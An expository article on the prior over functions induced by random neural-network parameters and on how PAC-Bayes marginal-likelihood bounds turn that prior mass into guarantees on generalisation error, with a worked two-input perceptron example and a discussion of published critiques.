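# The prior over functions in neural networks, and what it implies for generalisation error

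## From random parameters to a posterior over functions

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable values, called parameters. With fixed parameters, the network computes one function, which in an image classifier assigns a label to every image. Many parameter settings can produce the same function, and some functions come from a far larger share of the settings than others. So if the parameters come from a random draw instead of training, each function has some probability of appearing. These probabilities form a prior over functions, in the Bayesian sense of a distribution that holds before any data are observed.

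Generalisation error, written ε, is the probability of a wrong label on a new example from the distribution that produced the training data. The PAC-Bayes theorems (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") bound ε using the total prior probability of the functions that fit the training set. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) combined the prior with these theorems for neural networks in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They were responding to an experiment from two years earlier that had sharpened the question of why large networks predict well.

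### The random-label puzzle

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. They trained each network once on the true labels and once on random labels. A small version of the Inception architecture, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the training images in both cases. Its accuracy on test images was 85.75% with true labels and 9.78% with random ones, about what guessing would give. Neither run used data augmentation or weight decay, two common methods for reducing overfitting. Adding both raised the true-label test accuracy only to 89.05%, so most of that accuracy did not depend on them.

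In the same experiments, a plain fully connected network with three hidden layers also fitted the true labels perfectly without those devices, but it scored 52.39% on the test images. Two networks of similar size can fit the same data equally well and differ by 33 percentage points on new images.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n inputs in d dimensions. Those inputs can include both the training and the test images, so a large enough network has some parameter setting that labels every training image correctly and every test image wrongly. A function that labels every training example correctly is called an interpolating function. With two classes and 100 test images, there are 2^100 (about 10^30) ways to label the test images, and the network can produce an interpolating function for each. Nearly all of these functions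 score close to chance on the test images.

Classical learning theory handles such cases by limiting capacity, roughly the variety of labellings that a class of functions can fit. If the class is small enough, low training error implies low error on new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* why this account can't be saved by supposing that training only ever reaches a small part of what the network could express. A small class would have failed to fit the random labels, so training error would have been high.

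Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the popular reply that training favours the simplest interpolating function. They argue that the classical theorems concern the capacity of a whole class of functions, and they know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of a single function to low error. If simplicity means description length, for example, a function with a short description in one encoding can have a long one in another. The objection is fair, and meeting it requires a definite measure of which interpolating functions are likely, then an argument from that measure to error. The prior over functions is a candidate for the measure.

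### From parameters to functions

Let Θ be the set of possible parameter settings and F the set of functions that the network can express. The parameter-function map M sends each setting θ in Θ to the function f_θ that the network computes with it. Now choose a probability distribution over settings, with density p(θ). The prior probability of a function f is

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ,

where the bracket equals 1 if the setting θ produces f and 0 if it does not. The integral adds up the probability of all the settings that produce f, wherever in parameter space they lie. P(f) is in this sense a volume, weighted by p(θ), and one can estimate it by drawing many settings at random and counting how often f appears.

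The usual p(θ) resembles the distribution used to initialise the parameters before training, with each parameter drawn independently from a Gaussian or all of them drawn uniformly from a box. No uniform distribution exists over an unbounded parameter space, so some choice of this kind is unavoidable, and P(f) depends on it to some degree.

P(f) is uneven because of redundancy in the network, not because of how it is defined. If the weight leading out of a hidden unit is zero, for example, every setting of the weights leading into that unit gives the same function. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, trace the bias of the prior to this kind of redundancy, since functions that need few units leave many weights free. Rescaling is another source of redundancy. In a network with rectified linear units (ReLUs, which pass positive values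 on and turn negative ones into zero), multiplying the weights into a hidden layer by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, stress that this rescaling does not affect P(f), but arbitrarily changes many measures of how flat the loss is around a particular setting. Whether the favoured functions are generally those with short descriptions, a tendency called simplicity bias, is a separate and largely empirical question.

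### A function as a finite list of labels

In principle, a classifier assigns a label to every possible image, and there are too many to tabulate. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) therefore define a function as a labelling of only the training inputs and a fixed set of test inputs. With two classes, a function that fits the training set can be written as a string of zeros and ones, one digit per test image. They describe this as a coarse-graining of the functions on the full input space.

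Representing a function by its string of labels on a chosen list of inputs makes its probability measurable, but it means that two networks count as the same function if they agree on those inputs, even if they disagree on every other image. The string also omits the real-valued output behind each label, so it doesn't distinguish a confident answer from a marginal one. The probability of a string depends on the length of the list, because adding a test image splits each function into two whose probabilities sum to the original. A value of P(f) therefore means little without the set of inputs used to define f. The error computed from the string is the error on those test images, which approaches ε only as their number grows.

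The total probability of fitting the training data does not have this problem. It depends only on the training inputs, because splitting functions more finely by their outputs on the test images does not change the sum of their probabilities.

### Conditioning on the training data

Let S be a training set of m inputs x_i with labels y_i. If we assume that the labels contain no noise, the likelihood P(S|f) is 1 when f(x_i) = y_i for every i, and 0 otherwise. Under this 0-1 likelihood, a function that makes one error on fifty thousand training examples gets the same value, 0, as a function that gets every example wrong.

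The functions with likelihood 1 form the consistent set C(S), which part of the literature, for example *Kernel Interpolation as a Bayes Point Machine* (2021), calls the version space. Their total prior probability is the prior mass of the data,

P(S) = Σ P(f), summed over the functions f in C(S),

also known as the marginal likelihood or the Bayesian evidence. It is the probability that a network with random parameters labels the whole training set correctly. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over functions:

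P(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f is in C(S), and 0 otherwise.

Since P(S) is the same number for every function, it cancels when one compares two members f and g of the consistent set:

P(f|S) / P(g|S) = P(f) / P(g).

Conditioning on the training data removes the functions that don't fit and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. If f was a thousand times as probable as g before training and both fit the data, f is still a thousand times as probable afterwards. Any preference in the posterior for interpolating functions that generalise well therefore comes from the prior, which is determined by the architecture and the distribution of the parameters.

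P(S) also distinguishes true labels from random ones, which capacity cannot do. For m distinct inputs and two classes, there are 2^m possible labellings. A random network produces exactly one of them, so their prior masses sum to 1 and average 2^−m. If the training labels are random, the expected value of P(S) is this average. If they are true, P(S) may be far larger, provided the network's prior favours labellings of that kind. Rademacher complexity and uniform stability, two of the classical quantities that Zhang and colleagues examined, do not depend on whether the labels are true or random.

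### Guess and check

The posterior is the distribution over functions produced by drawing network parameters at random, discarding any setting that makes an error on the training set, and repeating until one fits. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) used this procedure, called guess and check, in place of gradient-based training.

Drawing parameters at random from the prior until the network's function fits the training set S samples the posterior over functions exactly. For a function f in C(S), the set of functions that fit S, the probability that the first t − 1 draws all fail to fit S and draw t produces f is (1 − P(S))^(t−1) P(f). Summing over all t gives P(f) / P(S), which is P(f|S).

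Guess and check needs 1/P(S) draws on average. For a labelling of 32 examples with average prior mass, 2^−32, that is about four billion draws. A prior that favours the labelling shortens the search, but Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, note that the computation needed rises quickly with the number of examples and classes. The earlier guess-and-check experiments that they set out to reconcile with other evidence stopped at 32 examples in two classes.

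A Gibbs classifier draws a function from the posterior and predicts with it. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) defines it as making a new draw for every input, so it can label the same image differently each time. Drawing one function and keeping it gives the same expected error, Σ P(f|S) ε(f), where ε(f) is the error of the function f. A majority vote instead combines the predictions of all the functions, weighted by posterior probability. Its error is at most twice that of the Gibbs classifier and can be much lower. If, for every input, functions with just over half of the posterior probability give the right label, the vote is always right, while the Gibbs classifier is wrong almost half the time.

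The volume hypothesis is that, among parameter settings that fit the data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume, so guess and check would probably find one of them. Equivalently, the posterior puts most of its probability on functions with small ε. If that is true, networks could generalise without gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of training error by which people train them. Authors also use the name for other claims. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, apply it to the idea that gradient descent tends to find minima of large volume, which they identify with flat ones, and they need a further hypothesis to get from flatness to generalisation. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), it is the idea that relative volumes, apart from the loss itself, are the main influence on which networks gradient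 descent produces. Both of these claims are about how training behaves, and the posterior by itself implies nothing about that. Pakman and colleagues, who define the hypothesis by generalisation error, caution that volume cannot be the foundation of an explanation, because whether a function generalises well depends on the target as well as the training set. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* treats whether the hypothesis holds for wide and deep networks as an open question.

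### A perceptron with two inputs

All of these quantities can be worked out by hand for a small enough network. Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are zeros and ones, are convenient for this because they have a finite number of possible inputs and need no coarse-graining. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) uses them as a model system for the same reason.

One example is a perceptron with two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and no constant (bias) term. It outputs 1 if w1x1 + w2x2 is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. The weights w1 and w2 are drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution with mean zero.

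Here 10 means the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, and so on. The weighted sum is zero on 00 whatever the weights, so the output there is always 0. The output on 10 depends on the sign of w1, the output on 01 on the sign of w2, and the output on 11 on the sign of w1 + w2. Both weights are positive with probability 1/4, which gives OR, and both are negative with probability 1/4, which gives the constant function 0. In another quarter of cases, w1 is positive and w2 is negative. The output on 11 then depends on which weight is larger in absolute value. By symmetry each is larger half the time, so this quarter splits evenly between "x1" and "x1 and not x2". The remaining quarter splits in the same way with x1 and x2 swapped.

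Now suppose that the training set S consists of two examples, 10→1 and 11→1.

| Function | Outputs on 01, 10, 11 | Prior | Fits S? | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/4 | no | 0 |
| OR | 1, 1, 1 | 1/4 | yes | 2/3 |
| x1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1/8 | yes | 1/3 |
| x2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1/8 | no | 0 |
| x1 and not x2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/8 | no | 0 |
| x2 and not x1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/8 | no | 0 |

Ten of the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs do not appear in the table, among them AND, exclusive-or and the constant 1. These ten have prior probability zero, so no training set can give them a nonzero posterior probability.

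The weights (w1, w2) form an arrow in the plane. Only its direction affects the function, so the variance of the Gaussian is irrelevant. All directions are equally likely, and OR and the constant 0 each occupy a sector of 90 degrees, while the other four functions occupy 45 degrees each. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved a general result that explains these fractions. For a perceptron without bias on n binary inputs, and any weight distribution symmetric under reflection in the coordinate axes, the number of inputs labelled 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1. For n = 2, each number from 0 to 3 has probability 1/4. Constant 0 is the only function that labels no input 1, and OR is the only one that labels three inputs 1, so each has probability 1/4. The two functions that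 label one input 1 share a probability of 1/4, as do the two that label two inputs 1.

The example 10→1 leaves "OR", "x1" and "x1 and not x2", with a total prior mass of 1/2. The example 11→1 removes "x1 and not x2", so P(S) = 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. Dividing each surviving prior by 3/8 gives 2/3 for "OR" and 1/3 for "x1", the same two-to-one ratio as in the prior. Guess and check would need 8/3 draws on average.

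The two remaining functions, OR and x1, differ only on the input 01, which is not in the training set. The Gibbs classifier outputs 1 there with probability 2/3, so it errs on this input with probability 1/3 if the target is OR and 2/3 if the target is x1. When all four inputs are equally likely, the expected generalisation error is 1/12 for OR and 1/6 for x1. A majority vote always outputs 1 on 01, which is correct for OR and wrong for x1. The target even determines whether the volume hypothesis holds, although the network and the training set are the same. Two thirds of the volume that fits the data computes the target if the target is OR, and one third does if it is x1.

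The odds also depend on the parameter distribution. If w1 has a standard deviation √3 times that of w2, it is larger in absolute value two thirds of the time. The prior probability of x1 then rises to 1/6, while that of OR stays at 1/4. After the same two examples, the posterior probability is 3/5 for OR and 2/5 for x1.

The two examples fit OR and x1 equally well, so the posterior's preference between them comes entirely from the prior. That preference helps only when it matches the target. With equal variances again, if the target is OR half the time and x1 half the time, the Gibbs classifier errs on 01 with probability 1/2, no better than chance. If the targets instead occur with their posterior probabilities, 2/3 for OR and 1/3 for x1, the error falls to 4/9.

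## How PAC-Bayes theorems turn prior mass into a bound on error

The two-input perceptron generalised well only when its prior matched the target function. For a real image classifier, nobody can write down the target to check the match directly. PAC-Bayes theorems provide an indirect check through P(S), the total prior mass of the functions that fit the training set S. If a random network labels all of S correctly far more often than random guessing would, most of those functions probably have low error on new examples too.

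### A bound for one function

A function f with error ε(f) labels all m independent examples correctly with probability (1 − ε(f))^m, which is at most e^(−ε(f)m). For example, a function that errs on 1% of inputs fits 1,000 random examples with probability about 0.00004. A single bad function therefore rarely fits by luck, but a few may if there are a great many bad functions.

The union bound deals with this. It is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Choose a total failure probability δ, and allot each function the share δP(f). Call f misleading if it fits the training set S even though its error exceeds

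(ln 1/P(f) + ln 1/δ) / m.

Putting this value into e^(−ε(f)m) shows that f is misleading with probability at most δP(f). The prior probabilities sum to 1, so the probability that any function is misleading is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, then, every function f that fits S satisfies

ε(f) ≤ (ln 1/P(f) + ln 1/δ) / m.

If the prior is uniform over N functions, ln 1/P(f) equals ln N, and the bound reduces to the classical one for a finite class. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) describes an unequal prior as a bet that some functions are more likely to appear than others. Such a prior makes the bound tighter for the functions it favours and looser for the rest.

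With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, a function with prior probability 2^−100 that fits all the examples has an error of at most 0.0072. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) gives a version for functions that make some training errors, in which ε(f) is at most the training error plus the square root of (ln 1/P(f) + ln 1/δ) / 2m. With the same numbers the square root is 0.060, so the bound for a function that makes even a few training errors is at least eight times as large as the bound for one that makes none.

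McAllester notes that one can read ln 1/P(f) as the description length of f. Sterkenburg and colleagues knew of no theorem tying the simplicity of a single function to low error, and this bound is not such a theorem, because it holds for any prior fixed in advance, including one that favours long and irregular functions. It works because at most 1/p functions can have a prior probability of p or more, and a small set of functions is unlikely to include a bad one that fits by luck. The argument still depends on the size of a class, as Sterkenburg and colleagues said such arguments must.

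For neural networks, the single-function bound weakens with every test image added to the list that defines f, because P(f) shrinks. A bound based on P(S) avoids this problem because P(S) does not shrink as test images are added.

### From one function to the posterior

*Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1999), the journal version of a 1998 conference paper, proved guarantees for Bayesian algorithms that hold for any prior and any source of independent examples. McAllester's 1998 theorem for functions that fit the data bounds the average error of the posterior, which is the expected error of the Gibbs classifier. The bound is ln 1/P(S), plus terms that grow only like ln m, all divided by m.

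John Langford and Matthias Seeger tightened the result in 2001. Their version covers every distribution Q over functions, including distributions chosen after seeing the data. It measures the distance of Q from the prior by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(Q||P) = Σ Q(f) ln (Q(f)/P(f)).

This is zero if Q equals P and infinite if Q gives any probability to a function that has none under P. Write ε(Q) for the average error of functions drawn from Q, and ε̂(Q) for their average error on the training set. In the form that Valle Pérez and colleagues use, the theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, every Q satisfies

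ε̂(Q) ln (ε̂(Q)/ε(Q)) + (1 − ε̂(Q)) ln ((1 − ε̂(Q))/(1 − ε(Q))) ≤ (KL(Q||P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

The left side is also a KL divergence, between the distributions of two coin flips that land heads with probabilities ε̂(Q) and ε(Q). It grows as the training error and the true error move apart.

Both sides simplify for the posterior. All its functions fit the data, so ε̂(Q) = 0 and the left side becomes −ln(1 − ε(Q)). On the right, the posterior divides the prior probability of every function in C(S) by the same number, P(S). The logarithm in the KL divergence is therefore ln 1/P(S) for each of them, and so is the average:

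KL(posterior||prior) = ln 1/P(S).

In the perceptron example P(S) was 3/8, so the divergence is ln(8/3), or about 0.98. Writing ε for the expected error of the Gibbs classifier, we get

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln 1/P(S) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

This is the marginal-likelihood bound. For large m, it guarantees an accuracy of roughly the m-th root of P(S).

The posterior has the smallest KL divergence from the prior of any distribution confined to C(S). For any other such distribution Q,

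KL(Q||P) = ln 1/P(S) + KL(Q||posterior).

A training method that picks interpolating functions with different probabilities than the posterior does therefore still has a guarantee, with KL(Q||posterior) added to the numerator. If the method never makes a function more than a million times as probable as the posterior does, this term is at most ln 10^6, or 13.8, which adds little to the bound when m is in the thousands. A method that always returns the same function f for a given training set is the opposite extreme. Its KL divergence from the prior is ln 1/P(f), which gives the single-function bound again, apart from small terms.

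### A direct proof, and a bound for a single draw

When the training error is zero, a short calculation gives the result without the general theorem. Each function that fits S gets weight (1 − ε(f))^−m, and every other function gets weight 0. A function fits S with probability (1 − ε(f))^m, so its expected weight over random training sets is 1 (or 0 if the function is always wrong). The average weight under the prior therefore has an expectation of at most 1.

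Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with a mean of at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Σ P(f) (1 − ε(f))^−m ≤ 1/δ, summed over the functions f in C(S).

Dividing by P(S) turns the sum into an average over the posterior, which is then at most 1/(δP(S)). Because (1 − ε)^−m is a convex function of ε, its average is at least its value at the average error. Taking logarithms gives

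−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln 1/P(S) + ln 1/δ) / m.

This is slightly stronger than the bound derived from Langford and Seeger's theorem, which also has to cover training errors other than zero.

The bound so far covers the average error over the posterior, but people usually train one network and keep it. The average error could be 0.134 even if 13.4% of the draws were always wrong and the rest were perfect. Applying Markov's inequality to the error itself guarantees only that at most 5% of draws have an error above 0.134/0.05 = 2.68, which is uninformative because an error can't exceed 1. Applying it to the weights (1 − ε(f))^−m gives a much tighter bound, because they grow exponentially with m. For all but a fraction γ of the posterior, the weight is at most 1/(γδP(S)), which adds only ln 1/γ to the numerator of the bound.

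Valle-Pérez and Louis proved a bound of this kind by a different route, using a lemma from McAllester's 1998 paper. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, and then with probability at least 1 − γ over one draw f from the posterior,

−ln(1 − ε(f)) < (ln 1/P(S) + ln m + ln 1/δ + ln 1/γ) / (m − 1).

They argue that the bound may be useful even if gradient descent doesn't follow the posterior closely, because it holds for almost all of the volume that fits the data. The argument is suggestive, but a training method could in principle favour the fraction γ where the bound can fail. A large enough network can express functions that fit all the training data but label every test image wrongly, and these must lie in that fraction whenever the bound is below 1.

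### Why functions give a tighter bound than parameters

Most PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks use distributions over parameters. The prior is often a Gaussian centred on the origin, and Q is a second Gaussian centred on the trained parameters. Widening Q brings it closer to the prior, but networks drawn from Q must still classify the training data well. The bound is therefore smallest when the trained parameters are small and the loss is flat around them.

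If Q_par and P_par are distributions over parameters, and Q and P are the distributions over functions that they produce, then, as Valle-Pérez and Louis prove,

KL(Q||P) ≤ KL(Q_par||P_par).

For each function f, Q_par and P_par each give a distribution over the parameter settings that compute f. The difference between the two sides is exactly the KL divergence between these distributions, averaged over functions drawn from Q, so it can't be negative. It measures how differently Q_par and P_par weight settings that compute the same function, and this weighting has no effect on the error.

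The difference can be very large. In a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, reordering the units leaves the function unchanged, so each generic parameter setting has 1,024! equivalent copies. The usual Gaussian prior gives every copy the same density. If Q_par covers only a small region around one copy, spreading it evenly over all the copies would lower the parameter divergence by ln 1,024!, about 6,078, without changing the distribution over functions. With 10,000 examples, a numerator of 6,078 already gives an error bound of about 0.46.

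The two divergences are equal if Q_par is the prior restricted to all the parameter settings that fit the data. The bound therefore loosens because Q_par is narrow, not because networks are described by their parameters. Valle-Pérez and Louis suspect that this is one of the main reasons why their bound is tighter than the usual ones, which use a Q_par concentrated around a single trained network. Narrow distributions are easier to work with, though, because the divergence between two Gaussians has a simple formula, while P(S) for a realistic network has to be approximated, usually with a Gaussian process.

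### What the numbers look like

With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the confidence term ln(2m/δ) is 12.9. The bound guarantees an error of at most 0.134 only if the numerator is at most 9,999 × −ln(0.866), or about 1,439. So ln 1/P(S) can be at most about 1,426, which means the prior mass P(S) must be at least about 10^−619.

| Prior mass P(S) | ln 1/P(S) | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
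| 10^−100 | 230 | 0.024 |
| about 10^−619 | 1,426 | 0.134 |
| 10^−1000 | 2,303 | 0.207 |
| 2^−10000 (about 10^−3010) | 6,931 | 0.501 |

The last row is for a uniform prior over all the ways to label 10,000 images with two classes. Under that prior, the training labels carry no information about any other image, so the bound is no better than chance.

With a prior mass of 10^−619, guess and check would need about 10^619 draws to find a network that fits. This mass is still some 10^2391 times the average for a labelling of 10,000 images. The bound depends on the logarithm of the mass, whose magnitude is about a fifth of a bit per training label, compared with one bit per label under the uniform prior.

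The confidence terms hardly matter at this scale. Lowering δ from one in twenty to one in a million raises the bound from 0.134 to 0.135. The single-draw theorem with γ = 0.05 gives 0.1342 instead of 0.1340, and the direct proof gives 0.133. If a training method made some functions a million times as probable as the posterior does, its bound would still be only 0.135. Nearly all of the bound comes from P(S), so an error in estimating ln 1/P(S) causes a nearly proportional error in the bound.

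### Choosing a prior by its evidence

A larger marginal likelihood, P(S), gives a smaller bound, so the architecture with the best bound is the one with the largest marginal likelihood. Bayesian statisticians have long compared models by this quantity. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) shows that the link between the bound and the marginal likelihood also holds for models that give a probability for each label instead of a definite answer.

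They measure the loss on an example by −ln of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. They then take a PAC-Bayes bound due to Olivier Catoni, which applies to losses confined to a fixed interval. For a given prior P, minimising this bound means choosing the distribution Q that minimises

m × (average training loss under Q) + KL(Q||P).

The first term is small when Q concentrates on models that fit well, and the second is small when Q stays close to the prior. The Q that minimises the sum gives each model f a probability proportional to P(f) multiplied by e^(−m × training loss of f). With this loss, the exponential equals the likelihood of the training labels under f, so this Q is the Bayesian posterior. Substituting this Q into the sum gives −ln Z, where Z is the marginal likelihood.

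The 0-1 likelihood fits the same pattern. The training loss is zero for functions that fit the data and infinite for all others, so the posterior is confined to C(S), the first term vanishes, and the second is ln 1/P(S). But Catoni's theorem does not cover infinite losses, so Germain and colleagues first restrict the prior to models whose loss stays within the interval. They also derive bounds for some unbounded losses, but the version that depends directly on ln Z contains a constant that doesn't shrink as the data grow.

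The result gives a reason to prefer models with high evidence, even if the prior doesn't describe the world correctly. However, a model with higher evidence may still have higher error, because the result only compares upper bounds. In the probabilistic case, the bounds apply to the expected log loss, which can be high even for a model that gets most labels right.

Choosing among priors after seeing the data requires a small correction. For K architectures fixed beforehand, applying the theorem to each with failure probability δ/K adds ln K to the numerator. With 1,000 architectures, ln K is 6.9, which is negligible beside the 1,426 in the example above.

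### Assumptions and scope

The architecture and the distribution of its parameters must be fixed before anyone looks at the training labels, or chosen from a list fixed beforehand. Otherwise one could find a function that fits S and put all the prior mass on it. P(S) would then be 1, and the bound would be 0.001 for any labels, including random ones. McAllester stresses that, unlike ordinary Bayesian reasoning, the theorem does not require the prior to be true. The bound holds for any target function, but it is large when the prior matches the target poorly.

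The examples must be independent draws from one distribution. If a data set held ten copies of each of 1,000 images, P(S) would be the same as for the 1,000 images alone, but m would be 10,000. The formula would then give a bound far smaller than the data justify.

Valle-Pérez and Louis also assume that the problem is realisable, meaning that some function available to the network makes no errors. This guarantees that a posterior exists. For example, the two-input perceptron gives AND a prior probability of zero. If AND were the target and the training set contained all four inputs, P(S) would be zero, so there would be no posterior and the bound would be infinite.

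The remaining assumption is that the classifier is sampled from the posterior, which training by gradient descent does not guarantee. To apply the theorem to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues made what they called an informal assumption that stochastic gradient descent samples the region of zero training error close to uniformly. Without an assumption of this kind, the theorem still applies to guess and check, but it applies to a trained network only if one can control the extra term KL(Q||posterior).

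Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem gives only an upper bound. The error can be very low even when P(S) is small, because all the functions that fit the data might have low error. The bound also covers only inputs from the distribution that produced the training data. In the perceptron example, suppose that only the inputs 10 and 11 ever occur. After training on 10→1 and 11→1, the Gibbs classifier has zero error, although the two remaining functions, OR and x1, disagree on 01. If 01 began to appear after training, the theorem would not limit the error on it.

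### Problems that defeat the bounds

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) construct classification problems that a trained model solves with negligible error, but for which a large family of two-sided bounds gives almost no information. These bounds limit the absolute difference between training error and true error. In an appendix, they extend the result to PAC-Bayes bounds for a single deterministic classifier. If the inputs have enough dimensions and the true error is at most ε, such a bound is at least 1 − (e^(3/2) − 1)ε, or about 0.965 when ε is 1%.

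Valle-Pérez and Louis replied that their theorem falls outside this family. It is one-sided, since it uses only the small chance that a bad function fits the training data perfectly, and it concerns typical draws from one posterior instead of a whole range of posteriors. They also noted that the construction covers particular data distributions, so the same bounds might still be tight on others. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy replied in 2019 by showing that one can compare the trained classifier with a nearby one from a class where two-sided bounds work, though Valle-Pérez and Louis noted that nobody had yet applied this method to deep learning.

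These replies show that the impossibility result does not rule out the marginal-likelihood bound. Whether the bound is small on Nagarajan and Kolter's problems, or on any other, still depends on P(S).

Livni and Moran pointed out in 2020 that PAC-Bayes bounds can fail even for thresholds on a line, which are among the easiest classifiers to learn. A simple version of the problem uses a row of points numbered 0 to N. A threshold k, from 1 to N, labels the points below k as 0 and the rest as 1. Any prior over these N thresholds gives at least one of them a probability of at most 1/N. Suppose that threshold is the target and the data consist only of the two points on either side of it.

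Once both points have appeared in the training set, the target is the only threshold that fits, and its error is zero. But P(S) is at most 1/N, so the numerator of the bound is at least ln N. A large enough N therefore makes the bound useless, even though the number of examples needed to learn a threshold to a given accuracy does not depend on N.

This is a real gap between what is learnable and what the bound can certify, but how much it matters depends on N and the number of examples. If N is 2^64, the number of values a 64-bit word can hold, ln N is only about 44. With a uniform prior over the thresholds and 10,000 examples, the bound is below 0.006 for every target. The example also relies on choosing the target after the prior, to be as unfavourable as possible. A worst-case target doesn't refute the claim that the prior of neural networks happens to suit the targets people care about.

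### How much of the explanation lies in the prior

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) prove in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds in the literature, the best possible guarantee depends only on how the prior distributes its probability over levels of training error. If this distribution were the same for a data set with real labels and one with random labels, both would get the same guarantee. A good bound therefore requires a prior that already favours functions suited to the real labels. This objection would apply even if the bounds were tight.

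One of their examples has two classifiers and 500 training examples. One classifier makes no training errors and the other is wrong half the time. With a prior probability of 1/2 on each, Catoni's theorem gives a bound of 0.062 at δ = 0.05. A prior concentrated on a single classifier with 10% training error gives 0.155, even though its average training error is lower (10% against 25%). The bound depends on how much mass the prior puts on very good functions, not on the prior's average quality. For the first prior, P(S) is 1/2 and the marginal-likelihood bound is 0.021.

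They also calculate how much prior mass is needed for MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. To certify an error of 1.5% with Catoni's bound and δ = 0.035, the prior must put more than 5.3 × 10^−12 of its mass on functions with less than 1.65% training error. A model that guesses every label independently has a chance below 10^−50000 of achieving that training error. Even a prior that sorted the images into 20 perfect clusters and labelled each cluster at random would put only 1.9 × 10^−20 of its mass on such functions.

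The prior mass required depends heavily on the theorem. If the functions make no training errors, a prior mass of only about 10^−387 is enough for the marginal-likelihood bound to certify an error of 1.5%. Randomly labelling 20 perfect clusters fits every image with probability 10^−20, which gives a bound of about 0.1%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues note that Catoni's bound is not optimal for good priors and that tighter bounds should need less mass. Their qualitative point still holds, because even 10^−387 is vastly larger than the 10^−60000 of a uniform prior over ten-class labellings.

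Many published bounds for deep networks obtain the necessary mass by training the prior on part of the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues argue that this gives little insight, since the prior must already generalise from that part to the rest. In thirteen of the fourteen such results they re-examined, using the rest of the data as an ordinary test set gave a better guarantee than the PAC-Bayes bound.

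That criticism does not apply to a prior defined by random parameters, because such a prior uses no training data. It also does not apply to the tight bounds that Lotfi and colleagues obtained in 2022 with a data-independent prior that favours compressible networks. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept those bounds but credit their success to compression, not PAC-Bayes theory. By the same reasoning, if P(S) is large for random networks, the parameter-function map that makes P(S) large is the main explanation for the low error, and the theorem provides the step from P(S) to error.

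They doubt that deep networks have a natural prior of this sort. They point out that, in the infinite-width limit, the output of a random fully connected network stops depending on the input as the number of layers goes to infinity. Such a prior doesn't favour real labels over random ones, and its bounds are loose or vacuous. This is a good reason not to assume that every architecture has a useful prior, but the result applies to extreme depth. For a network of ordinary depth, P(S) has a definite value, and Valle-Pérez and Louis estimated it for 19 architectures on five image data sets and obtained bounds better than chance.

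## Prior mass and the learning curve

The bound depends almost entirely on the prior mass P(S), which is a product with one factor per training example. Each factor is the probability that a classifier trained on the preceding examples labels that example correctly. This connects the bound to the learning curve, the graph of error against the number of training examples.

### One factor per example

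Put the training examples in any order and let S_i be the first i of them, with P(S_0) = 1. Of the prior mass that fits S_(i−1), let p_i be the share belonging to functions that also label example i correctly. This share is the probability that the posterior after i − 1 examples gives to the correct label, so P(S_i) = p_i P(S_(i−1)). Applying this to each example in turn and taking logarithms gives the chain rule:

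−ln P(S) = Σ −ln p_i, summed over i from 1 to m.

For the two-input perceptron, only OR fits the examples 10→1, 11→1 and 01→1, so P(S) = 1/4. In that order, the factors are 1/2, 3/4 and 2/3. If 01→1 comes second instead, OR is the only function left after two examples, and the factors are 1/2, 1/2 and 1. The factors depend on the order of the examples, but their product is 1/4 in any order.

A Gibbs classifier trained on the first i − 1 examples labels example i correctly with probability p_i. The bound guarantees an accuracy of roughly the m-th root of P(S), which is the geometric mean of these probabilities from p_1, when the classifier is still the untrained prior, to p_m.

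Very different histories can have the same mean. In the earlier example with 10,000 images, ln 1/P(S) was 1,426 and the bound was 0.134. A classifier with an error of 13.3% on every example would give the same ln 1/P(S). So would one that guessed between two classes on the first 2,057 examples and made no errors after that. Their bounds are equal, although after training the first has an error of 13.3% and the second has none.

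### Targets drawn from the prior

Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994) studied the same factors in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory* and called p_i the volume ratio. The negative logarithm of p_i is the information the learner gains from label i, so by the chain rule, −ln P(S) is the total information in the training labels.

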